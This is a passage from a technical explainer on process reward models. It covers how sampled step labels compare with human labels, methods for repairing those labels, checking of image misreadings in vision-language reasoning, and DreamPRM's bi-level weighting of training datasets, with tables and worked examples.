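| 3 | Finds "11/20" and reads it as November 20 | 0.5625 |
| 4 | Gives the final answer 11/20 | 0 |

Step 0 contains no claim that could be false, yet only one of its 16 continuations succeeded. If 1 in 16 is its true rate, a second round of sampling would have a 36% chance of producing no successes, which would change the hard label to "incorrect". Step 4 was labelled zero even though 11/20 is the date in the letter. Nine of the 16 continuations from step 3 matched the reference answer, so the reference probably has a different form, such as a date with the month written out. If so, step 4 got a zero because of how answers were matched, rather than because of a reasoning error.

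### Checks against human labels

Shao and colleagues compared their labels with human judgements on 160 steps from GSM8K. With a 70-billion-parameter completing model and four continuations, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time. Agreement fell when they sampled more continuations, as expected from the formula for hard labels, and they attributed the fall to false positives. The soft labels instead moved steadily closer to the human judgements as continuations were added. Larger completing models produced better labels, and a model that had not seen the questions in training produced clearly worse ones.

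The 86% figure has a margin of about five points either way because the sample is small, and it comes from grade-school problems with short solutions. Xie and colleagues ran a similar check on the harder problems of PRM800K, using seven completing models from the Qwen2.5 family. Agreement with the human labels was only 61.0% to 66.5%. Agreement didn't improve with model size. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 66.5%, while a 32-billion-parameter model reached 63.1%.

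The two studies therefore disagree about whether a more capable completing model gives better labels. This may be because the models of 2023 rarely went back to correct mistakes, so a more capable one mostly gave fewer false negatives, whereas a more capable later model also gives more false positives. The studies also used different solutions, and those in PRM800K are largely wrong but convincing, which may make them harder to label by any method.

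To test whether differences in labels affect the resulting PRM, Alibaba's Qwen team trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from different sources in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (January 2025). For the most direct comparison, they labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once by sampling and once by prompting a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to judge each step. They also trained PRMs on Math-Shepherd's data and on the human labels of PRM800K.

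They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which the PRM must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a PRM that approves everything scores badly. They also tested the PRMs on best-of-eight selection, averaging the results over seven text benchmarks.

| Source of labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
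|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Sampling (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, even though its dataset was the smallest. The comparison between human and sampled labels is confounded, because the human-labelled solutions came from GPT-4 and covered different problems. But the judge and the sampling procedure labelled the same solutions, and the judge's labels still led to a score 6.4 points higher.

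The PRM trained on the Qwen team's sampled labels did best on GSM8K problems, the easiest part of ProcessBench, where it scored 74.0 against 68.2 for the PRM trained on human labels. On the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH, it scored 19.8 and the human-label PRM scored 44.3. It found the first error in only 12% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions and wrongly reported an error in 46% of the sound ones. A lenient rule alone would explain the missed errors but not the false alarms, which would be expected if the completing model often failed on hard problems even after a sound step.

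The sources rank in almost the reverse order in best-of-eight selection, where the Qwen team's sampled labels came first and human labels third. The differences are small, and all four PRMs did worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2%. Still, a developer who looked only at selection accuracy could have concluded that sampled labels were the best available.

The clearest evidence on errors that don't affect the answer comes from 521 ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. The Qwen researchers report that a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the wrong step in 3.8% of cases, averaged over the four problem sets, while the same base model trained on human labels found it in 38.2%. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels therefore rarely finds such errors, at least in text mathematics.

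### Why a stricter threshold doesn't help

Reward models got worse when more continuations had to succeed for a step to be labelled correct, although this stricter rule should reduce false positives. The Qwen team tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 with eight continuations per step, and results on both tests got worse as the threshold rose. With images, stricter thresholds lowered VisualPRM's selection accuracy and also made it worse at judging steps. Its score on VisualProcessBench fell from 62.0 with a threshold of zero to 60.2 with a threshold of 0.25.

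The likely reason is that a higher threshold trades false positives for false negatives. For example, the model might succeed 30% of the time from a sound step in a hard problem. With 16 continuations, that step would be labelled "incorrect" in 0.3% of cases at a threshold of zero, but in 45% of cases at a threshold of 0.25. The threshold can't separate a sound step in a hard problem from a false step in an easy one, because both can have the same chance of success.

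The lenient rule, which needs only one success to mark a step as correct, may still miss many errors. People marked 29% of the steps in VisualProcessBench as incorrect, while the rule marked 10% in VisualPRM400K. Missed errors would produce a gap in this direction, but the gap doesn't measure them, because VisualProcessBench takes its questions from demanding benchmarks and its solutions from other models.

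### Repairing the labels

The Qwen team had more success by combining sampling with a judge. Their consensus filtering kept a solution only if both methods put the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the sampled labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

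Filtering also made hard labels clearly better than soft ones. Before filtering, the Qwen team had found no substantial difference between the two, as had Shao and colleagues earlier. The Qwen researchers argue that soft labels penalise sound steps from which some continuations fail, and that noise in the unfiltered data had hidden this disadvantage. Soft labels do estimate the chance of success more faithfully, but a PRM is supposed to learn whether a step is sound, so this argument partly answers the statistical case for them.

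The team's final 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on a larger set of filtered data, reached an F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench. It also found the wrong step in 53.9% of the solutions with right answers, and it beat majority voting in best-of-eight selection by 1.4 points. However, the filter requires a capable judge to read every solution, and it discards the solutions on which the methods disagree, which may include many of the most instructive ones.

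Xie and colleagues gave their judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, a narrower task. It checked whether each successful continuation explicitly corrected the step under test. If so, they counted that continuation as a failure for the step, even though it reached the right answer. In the sales example, the continuation that redid the sum would no longer count in favour of step 2, and the step's hard label would change to "incorrect". Using the judge raised agreement with human labels from 66.5% to 69.3% for the completing model used to build their training set.

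This filter does not help with sound steps that have low labels, because a later failure is not evidence about the step itself. Xie and colleagues therefore added a second stage, which uses the PRM to correct its own training data. They train a PRM, score every step with it, and compare each score with the current label. If the two differ by more than a threshold δ, the score replaces the label. They then train again on the revised labels, over three rounds with δ set to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

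They trained on 128,000 solutions with eight continuations per step, and compared PRMs after each stage:

| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling alone | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After removing self-corrections | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After three rounds of relabelling | 57.4 | 75.9% |

Relabelling is risky because a PRM with a systematic error could copy that error into its own labels. Xie and colleagues argue that few wrong labels remain after the first stage, so a strong disagreement between the PRM and a label more often means that the label is wrong than that the PRM's score is. By their own figures, however, about 31% of the labels still disagreed with human ones at that point, which weakens this argument. The procedure still seems to work, because the PRM gained 13 points on ProcessBench, which has its own human labels, and a PRM that merely reinforced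 its mistakes would not have done so. The gain in selecting solutions is less impressive, since majority voting among the same eight solutions scored 75.8%.

Two of their examples show how the scores of single steps changed, on a scale of 0 to 100. One solution factors 10101 as 3 × 7 × 481 and wrongly treats 481 as prime (it equals 13 × 37). The PRM trained on sampled labels gave this step 88.9, and the final PRM gave it 35.8. In another solution, a step correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23. Its score rose from 40.3 with the first PRM to 89.1 with the final one.

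### A label without continuations

Sampling remains expensive even when the labels are good. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, replace it with a calculation on the model's own probabilities. They measure how much a step sᵢ raises the probability of the right answer a to question q, and subtract the average rise for M wrong answers b₁ to b_M:

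rᵢ = [log p(a | q, sᵢ) − log p(a | q)] − (1/M) Σₘ [log p(bₘ | q, sᵢ) − log p(bₘ | q)]

Suppose a step raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers the probability of a single wrong answer from 0.1 to 0.05. With natural logarithms, the first bracket is log 3 = 1.10 and the second is log 0.5 = −0.69, so the step's value is 1.10 − (−0.69) = 1.79. A step that changed neither probability would have a value of zero.

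Lee and colleagues used four wrong answers per question, mostly produced by the model itself, and averaged the result over four wordings of the prompt. They then rescaled the values to lie between 0 and 1 and trained on them as soft labels. The method needs no continuations because the model only computes the probabilities of given answers. Compared with sampling eight continuations per step, it took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens.

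They relabelled 80,000 solutions from Math-Shepherd's data, leaving out extremely hard problems on which every step would have scored zero and favouring solutions with a mixture of good and bad steps. The resulting PRM scored 34.6 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.7 for a PRM trained on sampled labels for the same solutions. The calculated values were noisy for the first step, when the model is still far from an answer. Using a sampled label for that step and calculated values for the rest raised the score to 36.8 and took 70% less time than sampling labels for every step.

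The method needs the wrong answers. Without them, the PRM's area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random correct step outscores a random incorrect one, was 0.419, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. With both terms, it was 0.765. PRMs trained on sampled labels reached 0.759, so on this measure the new labels are about as good as the sampled ones, and their main advantage is that they take less computation to produce.

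These repairs have less support for images, because the Qwen team, Xie and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues all worked on text-only mathematics. The swapped bars in the umbrella chart show where the methods could fall short. A contrastive label would reward the misreading, since 25 and 40 support an answer of 15 as strongly as 40 and 25 do. Removing self-corrections would help only if the continuations included an explicit rereading of the chart, and under the hard rule a single continuation that reached 15 without one would keep the label "correct". Consensus filtering could remove the solution, but only if the judge read the chart correctly, which is why some developers now use judges to label perception steps directly.

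## Can these models tell when the image has been misread?

A step can follow correctly from a false description of the image. Take a right triangle with a hypotenuse of 20, an angle of 60° and a side y next to that angle. Here are two attempts to find y:

| | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Side y is opposite the 60° angle. | Side y is adjacent to the 60° angle. |
| Step 2 | So y = 20 × sin 60° ≈ 17.3. | So y = 20 × sin 60° ≈ 17.3. |

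The true length is 20 × cos 60° = 10, so both solutions are wrong. Solution A misreads the picture but reasons correctly from the misreading. Solution B reads the picture correctly but uses the wrong formula. A checker can find B's mistake from the text alone, but it needs the picture to find A's.

A PRM can reasonably approve step 2 of solution A, given step 1. But if it also approves step 1, the error goes unflagged because no step gets a low score. VisualPRM did this with the triangle that Gui and colleagues edited. For each of 100 questions, they also wrote a correct and a false version of one calculation and of one visual claim. VisualPRM scored the correct version higher in 95 of the calculation pairs but in only 64 of the visual pairs, where chance would give about 50. Part of the gap comes from the test's design, since a model can catch a wrong calculation without the image. Even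 so, 64 is a poor result for a model meant partly to check text against an image.

### Labelling perception separately

In *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning*, Ong, Pala and colleagues (2025) built a dataset that separates perception steps from reasoning steps. They had GPT-4.1 write five solutions to each question, each with numbered steps describing the image followed by numbered reasoning steps. They sampled 16 continuations from every step, but took the labels from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which judged the steps in order and stopped at the first wrong one. They discarded any solution that o4-mini approved but the sampling results contradicted.

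The dataset, VL-PRM300K, has about 290,000 solutions and 1.32 million labelled steps. The two labelling methods, o4-mini and sampling, agreed on only about 20% of the incorrect samples. PRMs trained on o4-mini's labels were better at choosing answers than PRMs trained on sampled labels at all three thresholds Ong and colleagues tried.

By o4-mini's judgement, 77% of the solutions contain a wrong step, and 86% of the wrong steps are perception errors. But about 199,000 of the solutions come from a single source, RAVEN. Its puzzles show a 3 × 3 grid of abstract shapes with one tile missing, and the solver picks the missing tile from eight options. Over 99% of the RAVEN solutions have a step that o4-mini marked wrong, so RAVEN supplies 88% of all the wrong steps:

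| Source | Wrong steps | Share that are perception errors |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEN (abstract puzzles) | 197,028 | 86.4% |
| CLEVR-Math (simple arithmetic about objects) | 10,134 | 96.3% |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 6,614 | 80.6% |
| DVQA (charts) | 4,233 | 70.4% |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 3,828 | 81.5% |
| VQAv2 (photographs) | 2,478 | 59.1% |

RAVEN has the most influence on this share, but the share is still high without it, at about 83%. Excluding CLEVR-Math as well lowers it to about 75%.

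The order of labelling probably matters more. Perception steps come first and o4-mini stops at the first error, so a solution with both a misreading and a bad inference counts only as a perception error. In RAVEN solutions, the first error comes at about the third step on average, usually while GPT-4.1 is still describing the grid. o4-mini also has to read the grid, so when it rejects nearly every solution, some of the misreadings may be o4-mini's rather than GPT-4.1's. The 86% is best read as the share of flawed solutions in which o4-mini placed the first error in the description.

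### Testing the checkers on false descriptions

Ong and colleagues trained two PRMs on this data, Qwen-VL-PRM-3B and Qwen-VL-PRM-7B, starting from Qwen2.5-VL models of the same sizes. To test them on perception alone, they built PerceptionProcessBench from PuzzleVQA, a set of visual puzzles with true descriptions of the images. GPT-4.1 reworded 1,000 of these descriptions and produced 1,000 false ones, each with one small change, such as a different colour or number.

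| Checker | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL without PRM training | 46.8 | 56.3 |
| PRM trained without perception supervision | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| PRM trained with perception supervision | 66.8 | 70.3 |

These are F1 scores, and a checker that approves every description gets 33.3. Training without perception supervision made the models worse at this task. Even the best model, at 70.3, still makes many mistakes, even though the test puzzles resemble the ones in the training data.

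RelProcessBench, by Gui and colleagues, is an independent test. A program draws each scene, so it can label claims such as "E is left of R" true or false without a judge. Random guessing scores 50. Qwen-VL-PRM-7B scored 62.3, compared with 58.7 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B without PRM training. VisualPRM, which was trained on sampled labels, scored 58.6, slightly below the 59.7 of InternVL2.5-8B, a general model of the same size. This supports the claim that models learn something from perception labels that they don't learn from sampled labels.

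RelPRM, which starts from VisualPRM, reached 68.4 after training on scenes of the same kind. Training with correct labels alone brought it to 65.1. Part of the remaining gain came from a consistency rule. The program moves an object so that a true claim becomes false, keeps the sentence unchanged, and penalises the model unless it gives the sentence a lower score. RelPRM did worst, at 64.2, on claims in wording it had not seen in training.

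### Does better perception checking select better answers?

Ong and colleagues used their PRMs to choose answers for five policy models. The gains with the 7B PRM, in percentage points over a single solution, were:

| Policy model | MMMU | PuzzleVQA | AlgoPuzzleVQA | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2.0 | 10.4 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.4 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
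| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 1.6 | 20.6 | 17.3 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.6 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Gemma3-27B | 1.6 | 16.8 | 11.2 | 3.6 | 8.5 |

The largest gains are on the two puzzle benchmarks, which are most similar to RAVEN, and the smallest are mostly on MMMU, which requires expert knowledge. The mathematics scores rose even though the training data contained only elementary arithmetic.

They also compared three ways to use the PRM. In step-by-step guidance, the policy model proposes several next steps and continues from the one with the highest score. In one-shot scoring, the PRM receives a complete solution as if it were one step and gives it one score. The third method averages the scores of the separate steps. Average accuracy over four benchmarks (all but MathVision) with the 7B PRM was:

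| Policy model | One solution | Majority voting | Step-by-step guidance | Averaged step scores | One-shot scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.2% | 53.5% | 51.7% | 51.0% | 54.6% |
| Gemma3-12B | 47.7% | 53.2% | 52.1% | 52.7% | 55.9% |
| Gemma3-27B | 51.3% | 59.7% | 58.9% | 57.5% | 59.6% |

Majority voting accounts for most of the improvement. One-shot scoring beat it by 1.1 and 2.7 points for the two smaller policy models and tied with it for the largest. These margins are slightly overstated, because the one-shot figure for each benchmark comes from whichever training set did better, the full one or a smaller balanced one. Picking the better result adds less than a point to each average.

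Ong and colleagues call step-by-step guidance the weakest method. That was true with the 3B PRM, but with the 7B PRM, averaging did worse for two of the three policy models. They found that averaging tends to let flawed solutions through, and suggest this may be because wrong steps are rare in the training data. The best selector in these tests, one-shot scoring, uses the PRM as an ORM, so it doesn't score the perception steps separately. With VisualPRM, neither method had a clear advantage, and the two were about a point apart.

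The perception labels still seem to help selection. When Ong and colleagues left out the samples with perception errors, average accuracy with the 7B PRM fell by 2.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 3.1 for Gemma3-12B, but by less than a point for the 27B and 32B policy models. They infer that larger models misread images less often. Leaving out those samples also removes about two-thirds of the training set and most of its wrong steps. The loss of data probably didn't cause the drop, since the balanced set is less than half the size of the full one and worked about as well, but the shortage of wrong steps could have.

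### Checking claims against a separate reading of the image

A checker that reads a confident description before it looks at the image may be inclined to accept it. Explicit visual premise verification (EVPV), the method in *Grounding the Score* from March 2026, avoids this by having a separate model read the image without seeing the solution. It has three parts:

1. **A checklist.** The policy model states the visual fact that each step relies on, or "null" if there is none.
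2. **Structured evidence.** An extractor model lists the relevant facts in the image as numbers, relations (such as "AB is perpendicular to CD") and structures (such as a cone on top of a cylinder). It does this once per question, and all candidate solutions share the list.
3. **A reliability score.** A program gives each of the M claims on the checklist a support score pⱼ from 0 to 1, based on how well it matches the list. A clear claim with no match gets 0, and a claim that the program can't interpret gets 0.5.

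The reliability r of the solution is the geometric mean of the support scores, with a tiny constant ε = 10⁻⁶ to avoid taking the logarithm of zero:

r = exp[(1/M) Σⱼ log(ε + pⱼ)]

A verifier, EVPV-PRM, scores every step from −1 to 1. The system then multiplies the score of each image-dependent step by

α(r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(r − 0.5))).

Suppose a solution makes three claims with support of 0.95, 0.9 and 0. Then r is about 0.01 and α is about 0.007, so a step score of 0.9 falls to nearly zero. If all three claims had support of 0.9, α would be 0.98. One unsupported claim is therefore enough to reduce the scores of all image-dependent steps to nearly zero, including the accurate ones.

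EVPV could catch the swapped bars in the umbrella chart. It counts a number as supported if it is within 15% of the extracted value, so if the extracted value is 40, a reading of 25 would fail but a reading of 38 would pass.

Multiplying by reliability pulls negative scores towards zero as well, so if the verifier has already given a misreading −0.9, low reliability raises that step's score. *Grounding the Score* counts a step as correct if its score is above zero, and the multiplication can't change a score's sign, so it can't change the verdict on any single step. Any improvement in those verdicts must come from something else, most likely the extracted facts, which the judge models also receive as text.

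EVPV-PRM scored 67.5 on VisualProcessBench, compared with 62.0 for VisualPRM. Adding EVPV raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score as a judge from 67.1 to 68.6, and Qwen3-VL-235B's from 58.5 to 65.5.

The results for selecting answers are less clear. Averaged over six benchmarks, accuracy with eight candidates was as follows (the averages here come from the six separate scores, which don't match the overall figures printed in the paper):

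| Policy model | One solution | Chosen by VisualPRM | Chosen by EVPV-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 36.7% | 45.1% | 46.4% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 41.1% | 49.6% | 50.5% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 48.5% | 54.1% | 58.3% |

The VisualPRM figures for the 8B model are the ones Wang and colleagues published in 2025, while EVPV needs new solutions with checklists, so the two verifiers seem to have chosen among different candidate solutions. EVPV-PRM also did worse than VisualPRM for the two smaller policy models on MathVerse-VO, where even the question is part of the image (29.5% against 35.8% for the 8B model), although a method that checks perception should do well there.

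EVPV depends on the accuracy of its extractor. Human annotators checked the extracted facts for 534 questions and found that 82% were true and that the lists covered 92% of the facts needed. Facts about relations were the least reliable, with 74% true, and VisualPRM also did poorly on relations in the tests by Gui and colleagues. Removing the extracted facts lowered the score on VisualProcessBench from 67.5 to 62.1, and shuffling them lowered it further, to 59.8.

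The method also relies on the policy model to declare its visual claims. In an audit of 1,780 steps, the models failed to declare 5.9% of the image-dependent ones. The rate ranged from 10.6% for the 8B model to 1.2% for the 38B model. These undeclared steps keep their full scores. Perceval, the PRM in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026), doesn't need these declarations because it extracts the image-related claims from the response itself and checks them one by one.

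### Checking crops and sketches

Some vision-language models now edit the image while they reason, for example by cropping it, zooming in or drawing on it. Researchers call this thinking with images. It allows a new kind of mistake, where a model could write that it is zooming in on the April bar but crop the May bar. A PRM that scores only the text can't detect the bad crop.

*Discriminative Visual Process Rewards for Scaling Thinking at Test-Time with Images*, an ICML 2026 paper, introduces DiscPRM, which scores visual steps as well as written ones. It checks whether an image operation is appropriate, whether the step is useful and whether the text matches the visual evidence. It was trained on VTReward-100K, a set of visual reasoning sequences with step-by-step supervision. Best-of-N selection with DiscPRM improved performance by over 5% on tasks that need visual steps.

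The paper presents its test set, VABench, as the first benchmark of how well PRMs detect errors in visual reasoning. *What, Whether and How?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) had already introduced one for thinking with images, with human labels on 12,714 steps. The best of the 12 general models tested as judges had an F1 of 45.7, compared with 80.1 for people. The judges mostly erred towards approval. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, recognised 79% of correct samples but only 39% of incorrect ones. Most models also did worse on steps that extracted part of an image than on written steps. Still, using the judges to choose among eight candidate steps at each stage raised accuracy by 1% to 8% for most of the policy models.

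### Does the checker see better than the model it checks?

A PRM can catch a misreading only if it gets something from the image that the policy model did not. In a vision-language model, a vision encoder first converts the image into numbers, and the rest of the model can't recover any detail the encoder drops. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) collected pairs of visibly different images that CLIP, a widely used encoder, represents as nearly identical. A policy model and a PRM that both rely on CLIP would probably confuse the same pairs. Training the PRM may not fix this, because some developers leave the encoder unchanged, as Chen and colleagues did for VRPRM.

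However, lost detail seems to cause only a minority of errors. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) used small probes to look for evidence of the right answer, such as an object's colour or shape, inside models that had answered wrongly. They estimate that the evidence was present but unused in 84% of errors by LLaVA, an open vision-language model, and 70% of errors by a Qwen model, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61%. A checker with the same encoder could therefore catch many misreadings if it is trained to use this evidence. This may be why perception labels helped Ong and colleagues' PRMs, which started from ordinary Qwen models.

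Models with different encoders can still make the same mistakes. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, studied 17 vision-language models from eight families and found that errors within a family were so correlated that all 17 together were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared three frontier models in pairs. The overlap in their wrong answers implies that two models with equal error rates would share about half their errors, and when both models in a pair failed, they failed in the same way 71% to 76% of the time. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), three independently trained models with different encoders gave the same confident wrong answer to each of six questions. The questions were selected because the models agreed in this way, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

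A stronger checker may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often on wrong answers, as do models with the same developer or architecture. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answers about images, then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5 to grade both these answers and generated images. In some conditions the graders missed more than half of the planted errors, and more reasoning didn't consistently help. Sometimes a grader described the error in its justification but didn't lower the score. The graders did better when comparing two answers side by side than when grading one at a time, as most PRMs do.

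None of these studies measures whether a PRM overlooks the misreadings of a policy model that shares its encoder. The closest result comes from Ong and colleagues, who used Qwen2.5-VL-7B both to propose steps and to judge them. Accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower than with a single unguided solution on all four benchmarks. Shared blind spots could explain this, but so could the model's lack of training as a judge. PerceptionProcessBench and the paired claims of Gui and colleagues can't be used to test this because their false statements are planted, and a checker has no particular reason to make the same mistakes. A direct test would collect a policy model's own misreadings, then compare how often checkers with the same encoder and checkers with a different one approve them.

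## How does bi-level meta-learning set the weights of training domains?

DreamPRM weights its 15 training datasets because Cao and colleagues consider some of them poor material for a PRM, with many questions that are too easy or don't need the image. They support this view with examples and earlier studies, without measuring how common such questions are in each dataset. (Removing the images and recording how far accuracy falls would be one way to estimate how many questions don't need them.)

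A domain weight is a number that multiplies a dataset's training loss. Finding good weights by trial and error is impractical, because testing every combination of three possible weights for 15 datasets would take 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, training runs. In DreamPRM (Cao et al., NeurIPS 2025), a single training run produces both the weights and the PRM.

The method uses bi-level optimisation, in which the objective of one optimisation problem depends on the solution of another. The lower level trains the PRM with a given set of domain weights, and the upper level chooses the weights so that the resulting PRM does well on a separate meta set. Researchers also call this meta-learning because the system learns part of its own training procedure, the domain weights, from data.

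### From weighting examples to weighting datasets

Machine-learning researchers had long used two conflicting rules for weighting training examples. When some labels are wrong, the rule is to give high-loss examples less weight, because their labels are the most likely to be wrong. When some classes are rare, the rule is to give high-loss examples more weight, because they often belong to the rare classes. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) pointed out that neither rule suits data with both problems. They argued that correcting a biased training set is ill-defined unless the developer has a small, clean validation set that defines what unbiased data look like.

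When a PRM is trained on Monte Carlo labels, a high loss on a step may likewise mean either that the question is hard and instructive or that sampling produced a bad label.

Ren and colleagues computed new weights for every batch of training examples. Their program took a trial training step and calculated how the validation loss would change if each example counted slightly more. It gave zero weight to examples that would raise the validation loss, scaled the other weights to sum to one, and then took the real training step. They estimated that this method would roughly triple training time.

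In *Meta-Weight-Net*, Shu, Xie and colleagues (2019) replaced the separate weights with a small neural network that takes an example's loss and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. They trained this network on a meta set, which in their experiments with rare classes held only ten images per class. The network learned both of the older rules from data, giving high-loss examples more weight when classes were imbalanced and less when labels were noisy.

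Developers of language models faced a related problem in deciding how much weight to give whole sources of text, such as websites, books and code. *DoReMi* (2023) describes a method that trains a small model and gives more weight to the sources where its loss most exceeds a reference model's. The resulting mixture also worked for models 30 times larger, and made training on the Pile, a large text collection, 2.6 times faster. *DoGE* (2023) describes a method closer to DreamPRM, in which a source gains weight if its gradient aligns with the gradient on a target domain.

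| Method | What gets a weight | Basis for the weight | Limits on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Each example in a batch | Effect on validation loss | Not negative, sum to one |
| Meta-Weight-Net | Each example, through its loss | Effect on meta loss | Between 0 and 1 |
| DoReMi | Each text source | Excess loss over a reference model | Sum to one |
| DoGE | Each text source | Gradient agreement with a target domain | Positive, sum to one |
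| DreamPRM | Each image dataset | Effect on meta loss | None in the published equations |

### The two levels of DreamPRM

The lower level uses these symbols:

- D₁ to D_K are the training domains, with K = 15;
- αₖ is the weight of domain Dₖ, and α is the whole list of weights;
- φ stands for the PRM's parameters, about two billion numbers;
- pᵢ is the PRM's score for step i of a solution, given the question, the image and the earlier steps;
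- mcᵢ is the step's soft label, the share of continuations that reach the right answer.

The loss on one domain is the squared error between scores and labels, summed over every step of every solution in the domain:

Lₖ(φ) = Σ (pᵢ − mcᵢ)²

The lower level looks for the parameters that minimise the weighted total:

φ*(α) = argmin over φ of Σₖ αₖ Lₖ(φ)

The weights stay fixed during this search. The notation φ*(α) is a reminder that different weights lead to a different PRM.

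The upper level judges that PRM by how well it predicts which solutions in the meta set end in the right answer. For each solution, let A be the sum of the step scores' log-odds, the same quantity that DreamPRM uses to choose among candidates. The sigmoid function σ(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−A)) converts this sum into a number between 0 and 1. Let r be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The meta loss, summed over the solutions in the meta set, is

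M(φ) = Σ (σ(A) − r)²

and the full problem is to find the weights α that minimise M(φ*(α)).

Cao and colleagues chose this loss so that the upper level would resemble the PRM's eventual task of combining step scores and picking a solution. The loss also makes the meta set easy to build, because the developer needs only sampled solutions and a check of each final answer, not continuations or step labels.

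The loss gives little feedback on the PRM's most confident mistakes. If all five steps of a solution score 0.8, σ(A) is 0.999. If the final answer is wrong, the error is close to its maximum, but the sigmoid is nearly flat there, so a small change in A barely changes the loss. The gradient with respect to A is about 90 times larger for a wrong solution whose five steps all score 0.6. A follow-up, *DreamPRM-1.5* (Cao and Xie, 2025), removes this sigmoid by comparing r with the average of the step scores.

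A developer could also train the PRM directly on the meta set, but Ren and colleagues warn that this leads to severe overfitting because the set is so small. A model with two billion parameters could memorise the answers to 1,000 questions, but 15 weights can't store that much information. They can only change how much the PRM learns from each of the 15 datasets.

### How a domain gains or loses weight

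DreamPRM alternates between training the PRM for a few steps and updating the domain weights once. Solving the bi-level problem exactly would require training a PRM to completion every time those weights changed.

Let gₖ be the gradient of domain k's loss at the current parameters φ, and let β₁ be the PRM's learning rate. Gradient descent changes the parameters to

φ′ = φ − β₁ Σₖ αₖ gₖ.

Only one term in this sum contains αₖ, so a small increase in αₖ changes φ′ at the rate

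∂φ′/∂αₖ = −β₁ gₖ.

By the chain rule, the meta loss after the step changes at the rate

∂M(φ′)/∂αₖ = −β₁ ∇M(φ′) · gₖ.

The dot means a dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. The upper level then takes its own gradient step, with learning rate β₂:

αₖ′ = αₖ + β₁β₂ ∇M(φ′) · gₖ.

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. A training step that reduces domain k's loss then also reduces the meta loss, and the domain gains weight. If the gradients point in opposing directions, training on the domain makes the PRM worse on the meta set, and the domain loses weight. If they are at right angles, the weight doesn't change. Ren et al. and Shu et al. derived the same rule for individual examples.

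In a simple example, a model with one parameter φ, which starts at 0, is trained on two domains, which both start with a weight of 1. Domain 1 has the loss (φ − 2)²/2, so training on it alone would bring φ to 2. Domain 2 has the loss (φ + 1)²/2, which alone would bring φ to −1. The meta loss is (φ − 1.5)²/2. The learning rates are β₁ = 0.1 for the parameter and β₂ = 1 for the weights.

1. At φ = 0, the gradients of the two domains are −2 and 1, and their weighted sum is −1.
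2. The training step gives φ′ = 0 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.1.
3. The meta gradient at φ′ is 0.1 − 1.5 = −1.4.
4. Domain 1's weight becomes 1 + 0.1 × (−1.4) × (−2) = 1.28.
5. Domain 2's weight becomes 1 + 0.1 × (−1.4) × 1 = 0.86.

Domain 1 gains weight because it pulls φ upwards, towards 1.5, while domain 2 pulls it down. Repeating the procedure gives:

| Rounds | φ | Weight of domain 1 | Weight of domain 2 |
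|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.52 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 1.94 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 2.08 | 0.10 |

This problem has an exact solution. With fixed weights, φ would converge to (2α₁ − α₂) / (α₁ + α₂), which is 0.5 for equal weights and 1.5 when domain 1 has five times the weight of domain 2. Domain 2 pulls φ the wrong way at the start, but it keeps some weight because φ would overshoot to 2 without it. A domain that looks harmful early in training can still belong in the best mixture.

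### The training set-up

Cao and colleagues drew on 15 datasets in four categories:

| Category | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Geometry | GeoS, UniGeo, Geometry3K, GeomVerse, Geo170k |
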